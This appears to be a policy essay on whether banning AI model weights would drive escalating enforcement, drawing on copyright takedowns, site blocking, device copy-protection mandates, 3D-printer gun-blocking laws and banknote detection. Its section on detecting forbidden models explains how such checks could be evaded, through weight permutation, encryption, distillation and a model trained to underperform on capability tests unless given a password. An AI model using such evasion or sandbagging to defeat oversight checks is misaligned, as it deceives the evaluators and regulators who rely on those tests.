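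Governments can also restrict AI research by asking companies to stop. In December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had asked leading AI companies to pause work on mathematics that could help break encryption. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the NSA disputed such accounts. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) did not announce a pause, but said that both companies had restricted access to the weaknesses they had found and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. Such a request requires no control over anyone else's computer, but unlike a formal licensing system, it gives outsiders no published rule or decision to challenge.

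## Control over networks: anti-piracy enforcement from takedowns to site blocking

Copyright law forbids people to share copies of songs, films and books without the owner's permission. People have broken this narrow rule on an enormous scale since the late 1990s, and in response copyright owners have asked more and more companies to help enforce it. They started with the websites that held the files, and by 2024 they were obtaining court orders against companies that only help people look up a site's address. Almost the whole software industry opposed the encryption rule, but copyright enforcement divides rich industries. Film studios, record companies and sports leagues want more of it, and internet companies mostly want less. Judges and legislators have rejected some of the harshest measures.

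### Takedown notices

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 protects hosts and search engines from damages for what their users post, as long as they remove infringing material promptly when the copyright owner complains. The owner has to find the material, and hosts don't have to monitor their users to keep their protection. If a user objects to a removal, the host must restore the file within about three weeks unless the owner sues.

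TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"* reports that takedown requests to Google's search engine rose from 250,000 a year fifteen years ago to more than five billion in 2025, or about 160 every second. The 2025 total is nearly a third of all the requests it has ever received. Software generates most of the requests, and many ask Google to remove links that were never in its index. Microsoft received requests covering 254.7 million links for its search engine Bing in the first half of 2026 and accepted 99.71% of them. People cannot be checking most of the links at these rates, though Google says its teams carefully review each valid notice.

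Evasion is easy because a takedown removes one copy or link, and the uploader can post another. TorrentFreak's *Google’s Piracy Purge* attributes the record number of requests partly to site blocking and earlier search removals, presumably because pirate sites keep moving to new addresses that copyright owners must report again. Takedowns can still help copyright owners. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier study in which a company got pirated e-books removed from websites and search results, and sales of the protected titles rose 15%.

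### Suing services, then users

American courts had already crippled Napster by making it keep pirated songs out of its index. In 2005 the Supreme Court held that the companies behind Grokster and a similar file-sharing program could be liable for their users' piracy because they had encouraged it. Copyright owners could therefore shut down a company that promoted piracy, but BitTorrent did not depend on any one company.

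From September 2003 the American recording industry also sued the people who shared music. Its investigators joined file-sharing networks and recorded the internet addresses of users who offered songs. Only the internet provider knew which customer used each address. The industry first demanded names from providers without asking a judge, which it believed the 1998 law allowed, but an appeals court disagreed that December. After that, the industry had to sue unnamed defendants and persuade a judge to order the provider to identify them.

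By the time the industry gave up mass lawsuits in 2008, it had pursued about 35,000 people. Most settled for a few thousand dollars. Jammie Thomas-Rasset, a Minnesota woman who fought her case, ended up owing $222,000 for 24 songs. The research that Danaher and colleagues review suggests that the legal threats made people share less, though most of the music remained available. In Sweden, a law that made it easier to take file-sharers to court raised music sales by 36% for six months, but sales fell back when enforcement turned out to be lax. Danaher and colleagues explain that enforcement moved from users to websites because pursuing users was expensive and unpopular. In terms of the fourth premise, copyright owners responded to widespread evasion by applying the rule where it was easier to enforce.

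Closing a site that stored pirated files did more for legal sales and viewing than closing one that only linked to them. In January 2012 American authorities closed Megaupload, which stored more than 25 petabytes of mostly pirated files, and digital revenue from Hollywood films rose by 6.5% to 8.5%. German authorities had earlier closed Kino.to, a popular site that only linked to films. New link sites replaced it, and people watched no more films legally than before. A site that stores forbidden model weights is more like Megaupload if few other people have copies they are willing to upload.

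### Warnings and penalties for subscribers

Under a system called graduated response, people whose connections are used for piracy get warnings before any penalty. France set up the best-known version in 2009, run by a new agency called Hadopi. Contractors working for copyright owners watched file-sharing networks and sent Hadopi the internet addresses linked to suspected piracy. Hadopi got the subscribers' names from their internet providers, then emailed them, sent them a registered letter and finally referred them for punishment.

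The original law let the agency, Hadopi, disconnect a household itself for up to a year. France's Constitutional Council struck this down in June 2009 because internet access had become so important to free expression that only a judge could take it away. Parliament then gave the power to judges. They ordered only one disconnection, for 15 days in 2013, and nobody carried it out. The government abolished the penalty a few weeks later but kept the fines. By 2020 Hadopi had cost taxpayers about €82 million, and courts had imposed about €87,000 in fines.

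The law was meant to deter people, so the fines are a poor measure of what it achieved. One study found that French digital music sales rose by about 25% as people became aware of the law. But a study of graduated response in six countries found no increase in cinema revenue. Subscribers could also avoid detection by switching to streaming or direct downloads, where investigators can't see other users' addresses.

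Britain passed a similar scheme in the Digital Economy Act 2010. Providers would have had to send warning letters, keep lists of repeat offenders and, if the letters failed, slow or suspend connections. Two large providers, BT and TalkTalk, challenged the Act in court and lost on most points, but the litigation and arguments about costs delayed the scheme, and providers never sent a letter under it. In 2014 the government settled for a voluntary programme, which sent educational emails without penalties from 2017 to 2019.

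The American version was a private agreement between the film and music industries and five large internet providers. From 2013, subscribers could receive up to six alerts, after which the provider might temporarily slow their connection or make them complete a tutorial. The agreement did not require providers to disconnect anyone. It ended in January 2017, and the film industry's trade association complained that the system could not deal with hard-core repeat offenders.

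### Cox v. Sony

Copyright owners also sued internet providers to make them disconnect customers. Cox Communications, a large provider that had not joined the alert agreement, received more than 163,000 notices about its customers from a monitoring firm. According to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026), Sony and other music companies argued that Cox knowingly kept repeat infringers for their subscription fees while disconnecting customers who didn't pay their bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion. An appeals court ordered the damages recalculated but agreed that Cox was partly responsible for its customers' piracy.

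The Supreme Court reversed that finding on March 25, 2026. A provider is liable for contributing to a customer's infringement only if it encouraged the infringement or offered a service tailored to it, according to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. A provider is not liable merely because it knows about the piracy and continues to provide a connection. All nine justices agreed on the result, but Justices Sotomayor and Jackson did not join the majority's opinion, according to SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*.

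If Cox had lost, every American provider would have had a strong financial reason to cut off households that private companies accused of piracy. The United States could have ended up with a harsher penalty than France's without Congress voting on it. The ruling prevented this for copyright, but Congress could still make cloud companies or internet providers liable for forbidden AI models.

### What British site blocking achieved

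In site blocking, internet providers stop their customers from reaching a site that remains online. The usual method uses the Domain Name System (DNS), which matches a site's name to the numerical address of the machine that hosts it. The provider's DNS resolver, the computer that looks up these addresses for customers, can refuse to answer for names on a blocklist. A provider can also refuse to carry traffic to the numerical address, which is harder to evade but blocks every other site at that address. Either way, the provider needs a list of sites but doesn't have to record what its customers do.

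Britain's High Court first ordered an internet provider to block a piracy site in 2011, and by April 2015 providers were blocking more than 125 sites. Danaher and colleagues studied three rounds of blocks. The providers involved had 98% of the market, so there was no comparable group of unaffected British users. The researchers compared people who had often used the blocked sites with people who had rarely or never used them, because any effect should have been largest among the heavy users. For the 2014 round, they followed 24,620 people who were paid to have software record their browsing. For the earlier rounds, they had only averages for ten groups of users.

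| Sites blocked | Visits to other pirate sites | Visits to VPN sites | Visits to paid streaming sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pirate Bay, May 2012 | Up at other BitTorrent sites | Up | No lasting change |
| 19 sites, November 2013 | Down at file-storage sites, no fall at BitTorrent sites | Up | Up 8% |
| 53 sites, November 2014 | Down | No clear change | Up 7% to 12% |

Blocking one dominant site mostly sent people elsewhere, as a Dutch study of the same site had also found, but blocking many sites made piracy inconvenient enough that some users paid instead. The inconvenience of finding new sites explains this better than fear of the crackdown, which the researchers also considered. Fear should have reduced all kinds of piracy, but in 2013 visits fell only at file-storage sites, which people usually reached through the kind of link sites that the court had just blocked.

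The effects were useful but modest. The researchers estimate that the 2014 blocks added 44,000 to 60,000 paying subscribers in a country with 22 million connected households. People who had visited the blocked sites more than 50 times a month still made about 16 visits a month, down from 85. The data cover only three months after each round, so some users may have returned later. The film industry's trade association helps fund the researchers' programme, but the researchers report that it had no control over the study.

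Smith reported in *Website Blocking Revisited*, based on an earlier version of the work, that the 2014 blocks cut total piracy among affected users by 22%. The published paper no longer gives the size of the blocks' effect on visits to unblocked pirate sites, because heavy users' visits to those sites were already falling slightly before the blocks.

Blocking one site that hosts forbidden models would probably have the same result as Britain's blocking of The Pirate Bay. It might work better against the largest models, since few people can afford to host a six-terabyte download for the public.

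### SOPA and PIPA

In 2011 members of Congress proposed site blocking for the United States in two bills, the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) in the House and the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA) in the Senate. The bills would have required internet providers to block foreign pirate sites through the DNS, search engines to drop them, and payment and advertising companies to stop serving them. SOPA would also have let the government act against people who offered tools for getting around the blocks.

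Engineers objected that false DNS answers would interfere with a new security system that lets computers check whether an answer is genuine. The sponsors dropped the DNS provisions in mid-January 2012, but opposition kept growing. On January 18, Wikipedia closed its English site for a day, and Google collected seven million signatures against the bills. Two days later, congressional leaders shelved both bills.

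American authorities shut down Megaupload the day after the Wikipedia protest, using existing laws. The company was based in Hong Kong but rented many of its servers in Virginia, so the government could act against the largest foreign target without new control over American networks.

After SOPA's defeat, Congress left site blocking alone for 13 years. Van der Sar's *Rep. Issa Files Competing U.S. Pirate Site Blocking Bill* dates its return to January 2025, when Representative Zoe Lofgren introduced a new bill. Darrell Issa introduced a competing bill in 2026. Both had been leading opponents of SOPA. Defeating a proposal can evidently delay it for years, but even its opponents may later support a milder version.

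### Overblocking in Italy and Spain

Live sport is harder to protect than films because a match loses most of its value when it ends. Italy's parliament voted unanimously in July 2023 for a system called Piracy Shield. Copyright owners enter the domain names or IP addresses of illegal streams, and internet providers must block them within 30 minutes. Neither the communications regulator, AGCOM, nor the providers check a request first. Providers get no payment for blocking streams.

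Less than a month after the system started, somebody entered an address that Cloudflare uses to serve many websites, and more than 40,000 sites became unreachable from Italy. In October 2024 a copyright owner had part of Google's network blocked, which cut Italians off from Google Drive for several hours.

AGCOM doesn't publish its blocklist, so in *90th Minute*, Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues used a leaked copy, checked against official and private lookup tools, to measure the damage up to June 2025. The list contained 10,918 numerical addresses. The researchers found that the blocks also affected 7,114 site names that were not on the list. They inspected the 1,931 that still had working pages by hand and confirmed that 510 had nothing to do with streaming, including the websites of a car mechanic, an accountant and a convent. They found another 665 such sites among those affected earlier.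 The average affected site stayed blocked for about 320 days.

These figures are minimums, because the researchers couldn't see every site or measure damage to services such as email. Nearly all of the 510 cases came from 131 of the blocked addresses, so checking for shared addresses before each block might have prevented many of them. Other damage came from leaving blocks in place, because companies rent out numerical addresses and a new customer can get one that an illegal streamer used months earlier. France limits how long its sports blocks last and, until recently, had its regulator verify each request. Sommese and colleagues think the time limits probably explain why France has had few complaints about overblocking.

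The streamers adapted. Of the 6,630 blocked site names that the researchers could follow, 4,039 (61%) later pointed to at least one address that was not on the blocklist. Evidence on whether blocking reduced illegal viewing is mixed. TorrentFreak's *Sports Piracy Damages Soar in Italy Despite ‘Piracy Shield’ Blocking Efforts* describes rising losses and a limited effect on piracy rates, while its *Piracy Shield May Reduce Illegal Sports Streaming, Traffic Analysis Suggests* covers Italian research suggesting that blocking may have reduced illegal streaming.

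Spain's football league, LaLiga, and the telecoms company Telefónica obtained a court order in December 2024 that lets them have IP addresses blocked during matches. Many of these addresses belong to Cloudflare. Because Cloudflare can encrypt the name of the site a person is visiting, internet providers can't always separate an illegal stream from a lawful shop at the same address, so they block both. Spanish users have repeatedly lost access to lawful websites on match days. In March 2025 the court refused Cloudflare's request to cancel the order.

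More than three-quarters of the addresses on the Italian list were in the European Union, where copyright owners can sue streamers or ask police to act. This casts doubt on the third premise, that no narrow remedy would be enough. But a court case takes months, which is too slow to stop the streaming of a two-hour football match.

### Orders against resolvers and VPNs

A customer whose internet provider blocks a site can switch in a few minutes to a public DNS resolver, such as Google's or Cloudflare's. A virtual private network (VPN) gets around both methods of blocking by sending the customer's traffic through an encrypted connection to a server elsewhere, so the provider can't see which sites the customer visits.

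Copyright owners therefore took these services to court too. In 2024 the French broadcaster Canal+ persuaded a Paris court to order Google, Cloudflare and Cisco to block more than 100 pirate sports sites on their resolvers. Cisco withdrew its resolver from France instead of complying. In May 2025 the court ordered five VPN companies to block about 200 sites. Van der Sar notes in *U.S. Site Blocking Bill Adds VPNs to the List of Blocking Intermediaries* that French judges rejected the argument that a VPN cannot block sites if it keeps no records of its users. A Spanish court has issued a similar order against NordVPN and ProtonVPN.

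In October 2024, Italy extended its law to DNS resolvers and VPNs, wherever the companies are based. The amendment also let rights holders request blocks on addresses used "predominantly" for piracy, without defining the word. The original law had covered only addresses used solely for piracy. By 2025, as far as Sommese and colleagues could tell, only Google's public resolver had begun to comply. AGCOM fined Cloudflare about €14 million in January 2026 for refusing to comply. In March 2025, AGCOM had also extended Piracy Shield from football to live broadcasts of films and television series.

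These orders restrict tools that people also use for privacy and security, but they do not forbid anyone to own a VPN or require companies to record what customers do. Determined users can still turn to small services and private servers. Blocking on resolvers can also affect people in other countries. Public Knowledge's *Oh Look, a New Censorship Tool* argues that public resolvers use one global directory and usually can't limit a block to one country.

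### The American bills of 2026

Congress now has two site-blocking bills. The DEFEND IP Act, which Lofgren and Senator Thom Tillis introduced in September, covers internet providers with at least 50,000 subscribers and public resolvers with more than $100 million in annual revenue. Van der Sar explains in *Unified U.S. Site Blocking Bill Targets ISPs and DNS Resolvers* that the bill exempts companies that provide only VPN services. Issa's American Copyright Protection Act covers internet providers, resolvers and VPNs with at least 100,000 monthly users in the United States.

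Under both bills, a judge must find that a foreign site is mainly a piracy site before the copyright owner can ask the court for a separate order to block it. Under the DEFEND IP Act, an order lasts a year and can be renewed, and the judge must consider less burdensome options. Providers can choose how to block a site and ask the copyright owner to share the cost. In Congresswoman Zoe Lofgren's *Lofgren, Cline, Tillis, Coons, Blackburn, and Schiff Lead Bipartisan Bill* (2026), the sponsors blame the failure of earlier efforts on a lack of due process and overly broad powers. Their bill is more careful than Piracy Shield, but it offers no compensation to the owner of a wrongly blocked site, while Issa's bill offers up to $250,000.

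Opponents doubt that safeguards solve the problem. Mullin (2026) argues in *Congress Has Another Site-Blocking Bill, And This One Targets VPNs*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, that site blocking would undermine basic internet infrastructure. Both bills also allow faster orders for live events, which caused problems in Italy and Spain. The bills will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first, and neither Issa nor Tillis will be in Congress to reintroduce them.

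### Whether failure or lobbying drove each step

If Volokh's mechanism explained this history, each failure would have created demand for the next power, but the dates only partly fit that account.

Mass lawsuits did lead to graduated response. When the American recording industry dropped them in December 2008, it announced that it would work with internet providers on warnings instead. Graduated response reached more people but was much milder for each of them, so it was hardly the kind of escalation critics fear.

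Courts, however, could order site blocking without waiting for warnings to fail. The American law of 1998 let judges order some providers to block specific foreign locations, a power that copyright owners have rarely used. A European directive of 2001 required member states to let owners seek orders against intermediaries, and a Danish court ordered a Russian music site blocked in 2006. Britain's High Court ordered its first block before the warning-letter scheme had started. Copyright owners sought several remedies at once and kept using the ones that courts would grant.

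The attempt to make providers disconnect customers also overlapped with the milder alert system. BMG, another music company, sued Cox in 2014, when American subscribers had been receiving alerts for less than two years. According to PYMNTS, a payments news site, the Supreme Court's decision in favour of Cox prompted the joint American blocking bill. The ruling may have persuaded Lofgren and Tillis to combine their efforts, but each had put forward a site-blocking proposal in 2025, well before the court ruled.

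The orders against resolvers and VPNs in Europe are the clearest example of an enforcement-need slope. People used these services to evade blocks, so copyright owners asked for the blocking orders to cover them too. After Piracy Shield's first year, an Italian industry group quoted in Piracy Monitor's *Italy* called for every intermediary involved in access to illegal content to help. But when Issa added VPNs to his bill between a 2025 draft and the 2026 version, American providers were not yet blocking sites under any such law, so he was following European practice rather than responding to evasion at home.

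*Disrupting the Internet in the name of copyright* (Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues, 2025) attributes Italy's original law to a small group of influential people, so angry voters were probably not the main force even in Italy. Football leagues lose money every week that people watch illegal streams, so they have a reason to keep asking for stronger powers after most voters have lost interest. A ban on publishing model weights could create a similar lobby if companies that sell hosted models started losing customers to forbidden copies.

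## Control over devices: copy-protection mandates

Site blocking can keep a file from reaching a computer, but it has no effect on files already there. Copyright owners therefore also asked for restrictions built into the devices that play and copy files. Between 1992 and 2005, American lawmakers and regulators considered a series of device mandates. A few narrow ones became law, but none covering ordinary computers took effect.

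### Why a ban on copying leads to the machine

A film studio can encrypt a disc, but the viewer's player has to decrypt the film to show it. In a sealed player, the decrypted film goes straight to the screen and the owner has no easy way to save it. A general-purpose computer runs whatever program its owner installs, including one that saves the decrypted film as an ordinary file that plays on any machine without restrictions.

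Marking a file "do not copy" has the same weakness. The mark works only on machines programmed to look for it, and the Darknet paper argues that one unprotected copy can supply everyone else. Such a restriction is therefore reliable only if every machine that can handle the file enforces it and owners can't remove it.

### Digital audio recorders, 1992

Copies of analogue cassettes got worse with each generation, but the digital tape recorders of the late 1980s made copies as good as the original. Record companies threatened to sue the manufacturers, and the two sides eventually took a compromise to Congress. The resulting Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, now the chapter *Digital Audio Recording Devices and Media* in American copyright law, forbids anyone to make, import or distribute a consumer digital audio recorder without the Serial Copy Management System or an equivalent. A recorder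 with this system can copy an original disc any number of times, but it marks each copy, and recorders with the system will not copy a marked one. Manufacturers also pay royalties of 2% on recorders and 3% on blank media. In return, copyright owners may not sue consumers for copying music at home for noncommercial use.

The duty applies only to machines whose recording function is designed or marketed primarily for copying music. Computers copy music, but that is not their main purpose. The act also excludes objects containing computer programs, such as hard drives, from its definition of a "digital musical recording".

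In 1998 Diamond Multimedia released the Rio, a pocket player for music files copied from a computer. The recording industry sued because the Rio lacked the copying controls the act required. In *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc*, Judge O'Scannlain (1999) ruled for a federal appeals court that the act did not cover the player, because it copied from a hard drive. He accepted that people could avoid the controls by passing music through a computer, but thought Congress had left that gap deliberately. Frankfurt Kurnit's *I'm in Love With My Car* describes a later ruling that the act does not cover hard drives built into cars either. Because the mandate stayed as narrow as Congress had made it, it had almost no effect on the file sharing that began in the same years.

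### The ban on circumvention tools, 1998

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to break the digital locks that control access to copyrighted works, or to distribute tools designed mainly for breaking them. Under one clause, makers of electronics and computers need not design their products to respond to any particular lock. But the Act did require new analogue VHS recorders, from April 2000, to respond to a signal that studios added to their tapes to make copies too distorted to watch.

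The ban on tools still gave studios considerable control over devices. They encrypted DVDs, and an industry association licensed the keys only to manufacturers that accepted its conditions, including limits on copying and on playing discs from other regions. A company could build a player without a licence only by breaking the encryption, and the 1998 law made it illegal to sell such a player. Studios got these restrictions into nearly every DVD player through contracts, without a mandate.

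In October 1999 Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian fifteen-year-old, published DeCSS, a program that removed the encryption from DVDs. Film studios sued Eric Corley, whose hacker magazine *2600* had posted the program online. A judge ordered Corley to take it down and stop linking to other copies, and a federal appeals court upheld the order in 2001. A Norwegian court acquitted Johansen, and free programs that decrypt DVDs are still easy to find. Like the encryption export rule, the law was more effective against companies. In 2004 American judges ordered 321 Studios to stop selling its DVD-copying software, and the firm closed that summer.

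### The Hollings bill, 2002

In March 2002 Senator Ernest Hollings of South Carolina proposed a bill to close the gap that the 1992 act had left. His Consumer Broadband and Digital Television Promotion Act would have covered any hardware or software that could reproduce copyrighted works in digital form, turn them into pictures and sound, or retrieve them for a device that could. Computers, phones and operating systems met this definition. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, published a running list of unlikely products that the bill would have covered, including singing toys.

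The bill left open which security technology manufacturers would have to build in. Device makers and copyright owners would have had a year to agree on a standard, and if they failed, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telephones, would have written one. Once a standard was set, nobody could have sold a new device without the required technology or removed it from a device.

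Disney supported the bill. Intel and most other technology companies opposed it, and their industry was many times larger than the film industry. Patrick Leahy, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, opposed it too, and the bill never came to a vote.

### The broadcast flag and the analogue hole, 2003 to 2005

Television stations broadcast digital programmes without encryption, so a viewer with a computer could save a perfect copy and put it online. Studios warned that they would keep their best films off the air unless receivers prevented this. In November 2003 the FCC ordered manufacturers to make receivers recognise the broadcast flag, a marker that stations could add to the signal. Every device made after July 1, 2005 that could receive digital broadcasts, including computer tuner cards, would have had to limit flagged programmes to approved recording methods and outputs. These devices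 would also have had to resist tampering by ordinary users, which would have ruled out tuner software that owners could modify.

Library associations and consumer groups sued. In May 2005, eight weeks before the deadline, a federal appeals court struck the rule down. The judges held that Congress had given the FCC power over the transmission of programmes, but not over what a machine does with a programme it has already received. Supporters asked Congress to grant that power, but it never did.

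Even perfect digital copy protection leaves what studios called the analogue hole. A protected film has to become an ordinary picture before anyone can watch it, and a viewer can feed the analogue video signal into a device that makes a new, unprotected digital copy. In December 2005 Representatives James Sensenbrenner and John Conyers introduced a bill to close the hole. Manufacturers would have had to build almost any device that converts analogue video to digital so that it detected and obeyed two kinds of mark, one carried as data alongside the picture and the other hidden in the picture. When Felten asked how the hidden mark worked, the company that owned it wanted $10,000 and a promise of secrecy. The bill did not get out of committee.

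### Doctorow's war on general-purpose computing

In *The Coming War on General Computation*, a talk to a hacker conference in Berlin in December 2011, the novelist and digital-rights campaigner Cory Doctorow drew on these fights to argue that nobody knows how to build a computer that runs every program except the ones that copy films, just as nobody can make a wheel that fails to turn for bank robbers. Legislators, he said, assume they can remove one feature from a computer, as they can ban hands-free phones in cars and leave the car intact. The nearest substitute is a computer containing a program that detects forbidden uses and blocks them even if the owner objects. Since the owner would want to remove that program, it also has to be hidden or protected, as spyware is. Doctorow expected other industries and regulators to follow copyright holders in making such demands, with better reasons,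 as computers spread into cars, radios and 3D printers.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, supports the technical part of this. It shows that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program will behave in a given way. But the theorem only rules out perfect detection, and a rule can often work without that. Antivirus software, for example, can't recognise every virus but stops many of them.

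The political part of Volokh's account fits the copyright record less well. Congress left computers out of the 1992 act and did not pass the bills of 2002 and 2005, and a court struck down the broadcast flag. Film studios, not the angry voters in his account, demanded the restrictions. Their demand failed because the companies that would have had to build the restrictions were richer and better organised.

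Doctorow was right that locked devices would spread, but companies installed most of the locks by choice. Game consoles run only approved programs, and for years Apple let most iPhone owners install apps only from its own store. The studios closed much of the analogue hole by contract, through a Blu-ray licence that barred new players from outputting films as analogue video after 2013. These locks matter, and the 1998 law helps protect them, but anyone can still buy a laptop that runs whatever they like, a freedom the Hollings bill would have ended.

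### 3D printers, 2026

A 3D printer builds an object in layers from a digital design, and some people use one to make "ghost guns", which have no serial number for the police to trace. *Firearms* (2026), the California Senate Committee on Public Safety's analysis of the Californian bill, describes how the state's gun laws came to cover printers. In 2022 California restricted who could own computer-controlled milling machines made mainly for producing guns. It extended the restriction to 3D printers in 2023, and in 2025 it banned helping someone else make a gun illegally. By June 2026 legislators were debating whether to require every 3D printer to block the printing of guns.

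New York acted first, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed its mandate on May 27, 2026, seven years after the state had outlawed 3D-printed guns, according to *As California Debates AB 2047, New York’s Law Targeting 3D Printed Guns*. The New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) defines the required technology as one that stops a printer from starting any job until an algorithm has checked the file and found that it would not produce a gun or an illegal gun part. The definition of a printer includes computer-controlled mills. In July, before New York's rules had taken effect, Rory Mir of the Electronic Frontier Foundation warned in *Don’t Repeat NY’s 3D Printing Blunder* (2026) that other states might follow. California's governor approved that state's version, AB 2047, on September 26.

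No printer has to contain a block yet. In New York, a group of experts must first recommend standards, and the state need not write any rules if the group finds the technology infeasible. The ban on selling printers without the block starts a year after the rules appear. California's rules depend on ASTM International, a private standards body. Under the final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), the state's Department of Justice must first determine that ASTM has published a standard showing that blocking is feasible. The department then has two years to write rules, and the sales ban follows a year later. If it found such a standard in July 2027 and used all its time, the ban would begin in July 2030. If ASTM has published nothing by July 2029, the department can stop checking. Morales (2026), in *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law*, reports that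 existing machines are exempt, though the bill has no explicit exception for selling one second-hand.

The successive drafts in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) also show legislators scaling back the bill. Early versions required the state to certify detection algorithms and publish a list of approved printers, and made it a crime to disable the block to make guns. Legislators removed all three provisions before the bill passed.

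People disagree about whether the technology can work. In Lieb (2026), *Some people are making guns with 3D printers*, an employee of a company that sells software for comparing shapes calls it mature and ready for this use. Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, says that criminals will alter their designs or print elsewhere. Mir points out that the technology can also flag harmless objects, since a pipe can look like a gun part and an S-shaped wall hook can look like the piece that turns a semiautomatic weapon into a machine gun. The Californian committee expected the technology to miss some gun parts and flag some harmless objects.

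Opponents quoted in the committee's analysis also argue that printers have too little computing power to check designs themselves, so manufacturers would have to scan every job on their own servers, where they could see what each customer makes. Under the June draft, a manufacturer could comply by building a printer that accepts instructions from only one approved program. This resembles what Doctorow described, where a rule about one kind of object restricts the owner's choice of software.

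Colorado is a clear example of the enforcement-need slope. In Everytown's *Governor Polis Signs HB 1144 Into Law*, advocates welcome a new ban on printing guns and ask legislators to regulate the design files and require blocking technology next. Washington State considered a restriction on use and a blocking requirement at the same time, but adopted only the restriction. On March 24, its governor signed a bill restricting the use of 3D printers to make guns (NRA-ILA, *Washington*, 2026). A separate bill requiring blocking technology in printers had died twelve days earlier (BillTrack50, 2026).

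The printer laws are better evidence for escalation than anything in the copyright record, because two large states have passed mandates for a machine with mostly innocent uses. These laws may change printers everywhere, since Syracuse Law Review's *"Blueprint Blocking" is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* predicts that manufacturers will adopt one design for all markets. Two differences from 2002 probably explain why the bills passed. Guns frighten voters more than copied films do, and the printer industry is small and divided. Decker's association supported both bills although he told Lieb that they were "not going to work". A mandate against dangerous AI models would also benefit from voters' fear, but it would affect the companies that make computers and chips, which are far more powerful than printer makers.

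### Why banknote detection stayed narrow

Many colour copiers will not copy banknotes. In 2002 Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, worked out that some of them detect a pattern of five small rings, which central banks print on notes in many currencies. Image software uses a different detector, which a group of central banks developed and gives to manufacturers. Adobe added it to Photoshop in 2003, and users who tried to open a scan of a banknote got a warning instead of the picture.

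This restriction has existed for decades without growing into general control over what people copy. The central banks had an unusually easy job, because they design the notes that the machine has to recognise. They can put the same mark on billions of notes, and almost nothing else contains it, so the detector rarely blocks other images. The detector needs no internet connection and few updates. Counterfeiters can't change the design much, because a forged note has to look like a real one.

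The banks could also tolerate evasion. Anyone can use an older program or one without the detector, such as the free image editor GIMP. But a forger still has to imitate the paper, the raised ink and the hologram, then spend the notes without getting caught. The detector only has to discourage people who would otherwise print a few notes on an office copier, so governments had little reason to force it on every program.

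Counterfeiting did lead to one measure that was more intrusive. Many colour laser printers mark every colour page with tiny yellow dots that are almost invisible. In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation decoded the dots from one Xerox model and found the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing. Manufacturers had added such codes to help governments trace forgers, but they also appear on other colour documents, including anonymous political leaflets.

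### What a block on AI models would have to detect

A law could require computers to refuse to run forbidden AI models. The simplest block would compare files with a list of hashes, but changing a single weight would defeat it. A better block would compare the weights themselves with those of forbidden models. This is harder than detecting banknotes, because a forged note has to look like the original, while a model's weights can differ from the original's as long as the model still works the same.

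Neural networks make disguise easy, because the order of the units within a layer doesn't matter. Take a simple network that multiplies its input x by a grid of weights W₁, applies a function f to each result separately, and multiplies by a second grid W₂. Its output is W₂f(W₁x). If P is a reordering of the middle units and P⁻¹ undoes it, then

(W₂P⁻¹) f(PW₁x) = W₂ f(W₁x).

The new grids PW₁ and W₂P⁻¹ have their numbers in different places, but the output is identical. A layer of 1,000 units has about 10²⁵⁶⁷ possible orders. Some statistical tests can detect a copy that has been reordered this way, but they miss distilled copies. The user can also encrypt the file, so the machine would have to inspect the weights in memory while the model runs.

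Alternatively, the block could test what a model can do. It would have to ask every model on every computer questions about, say, breaking into networks, and judge the answers. Someone could train a model to answer badly unless the user first typed a password. Even without this trick, the answers would be hard to judge, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. If people share two million lawful models, a test that wrongly flags one in a thousand would block 2,000 of them.

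The chip itself could look for suspicious patterns of computation, but forbidden and permitted models perform mostly the same multiplications. The chip maker Nvidia tried something easier in 2021, when it limited how fast some of its gaming cards could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Mining is a single fixed calculation, far more distinctive than running a particular model. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally released software that removed the limit from one card, and in May 2022 a mining company published a program that restored full speed on most of the others. (Location checks in AI chips are a simpler idea, since a chip only has to establish where it is, not which model it is running.)

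A government could avoid having to recognize banned models by requiring computers to run only models with an approved digital signature, as consoles run only approved games. But a model is a set of numbers plus a fairly short program that multiplies them, and a competent programmer can write that program in a few days. To prevent this, computers would have to block all unapproved software, not just unapproved models. That requirement would be broader than anything in the Hollings bill, and it still would not cover the computers people already own.

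A much weaker block might be worth having. Companies that make popular programs for running models at home could voluntarily block exact copies of a few forbidden models, much as Adobe's software blocks images of banknotes. Anyone determined could get around this in minutes, so it would suit only rules against casual misuse.

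## National network filtering and VPN bans

In 2009 the Chinese government ordered manufacturers to supply filtering software called Green Dam with every new personal computer. Users, manufacturers and foreign governments objected, and officials postponed the order the day before it took effect. They later limited the software to places such as schools and internet cafés. China could give up this device mandate because it was already filtering the country's networks. A national filter, combined with restrictions on the tools for getting past it, is the furthest any large country has gone in controlling what people can download.

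### How a filter leads to restrictions on VPNs

National filters block numerical addresses and site names, as British providers do with pirate sites. They also use traffic inspection, which examines data as it crosses the network. When most web pages were unencrypted, a filter could search them for forbidden words. Encryption now hides the contents of most pages, but browsers usually still send the site's name in readable form when they open a connection. If the name is on the filter's list, the filter can cut the connection. Some newer connections encrypt the name too. Human Rights Watch's *Disrupted, Throttled, and Blocked* (2025) reports that Russia began blocking one method of doing this, offered by Cloudflare, in November 2024, and that users had trouble reaching thousands of websites that relied on it.

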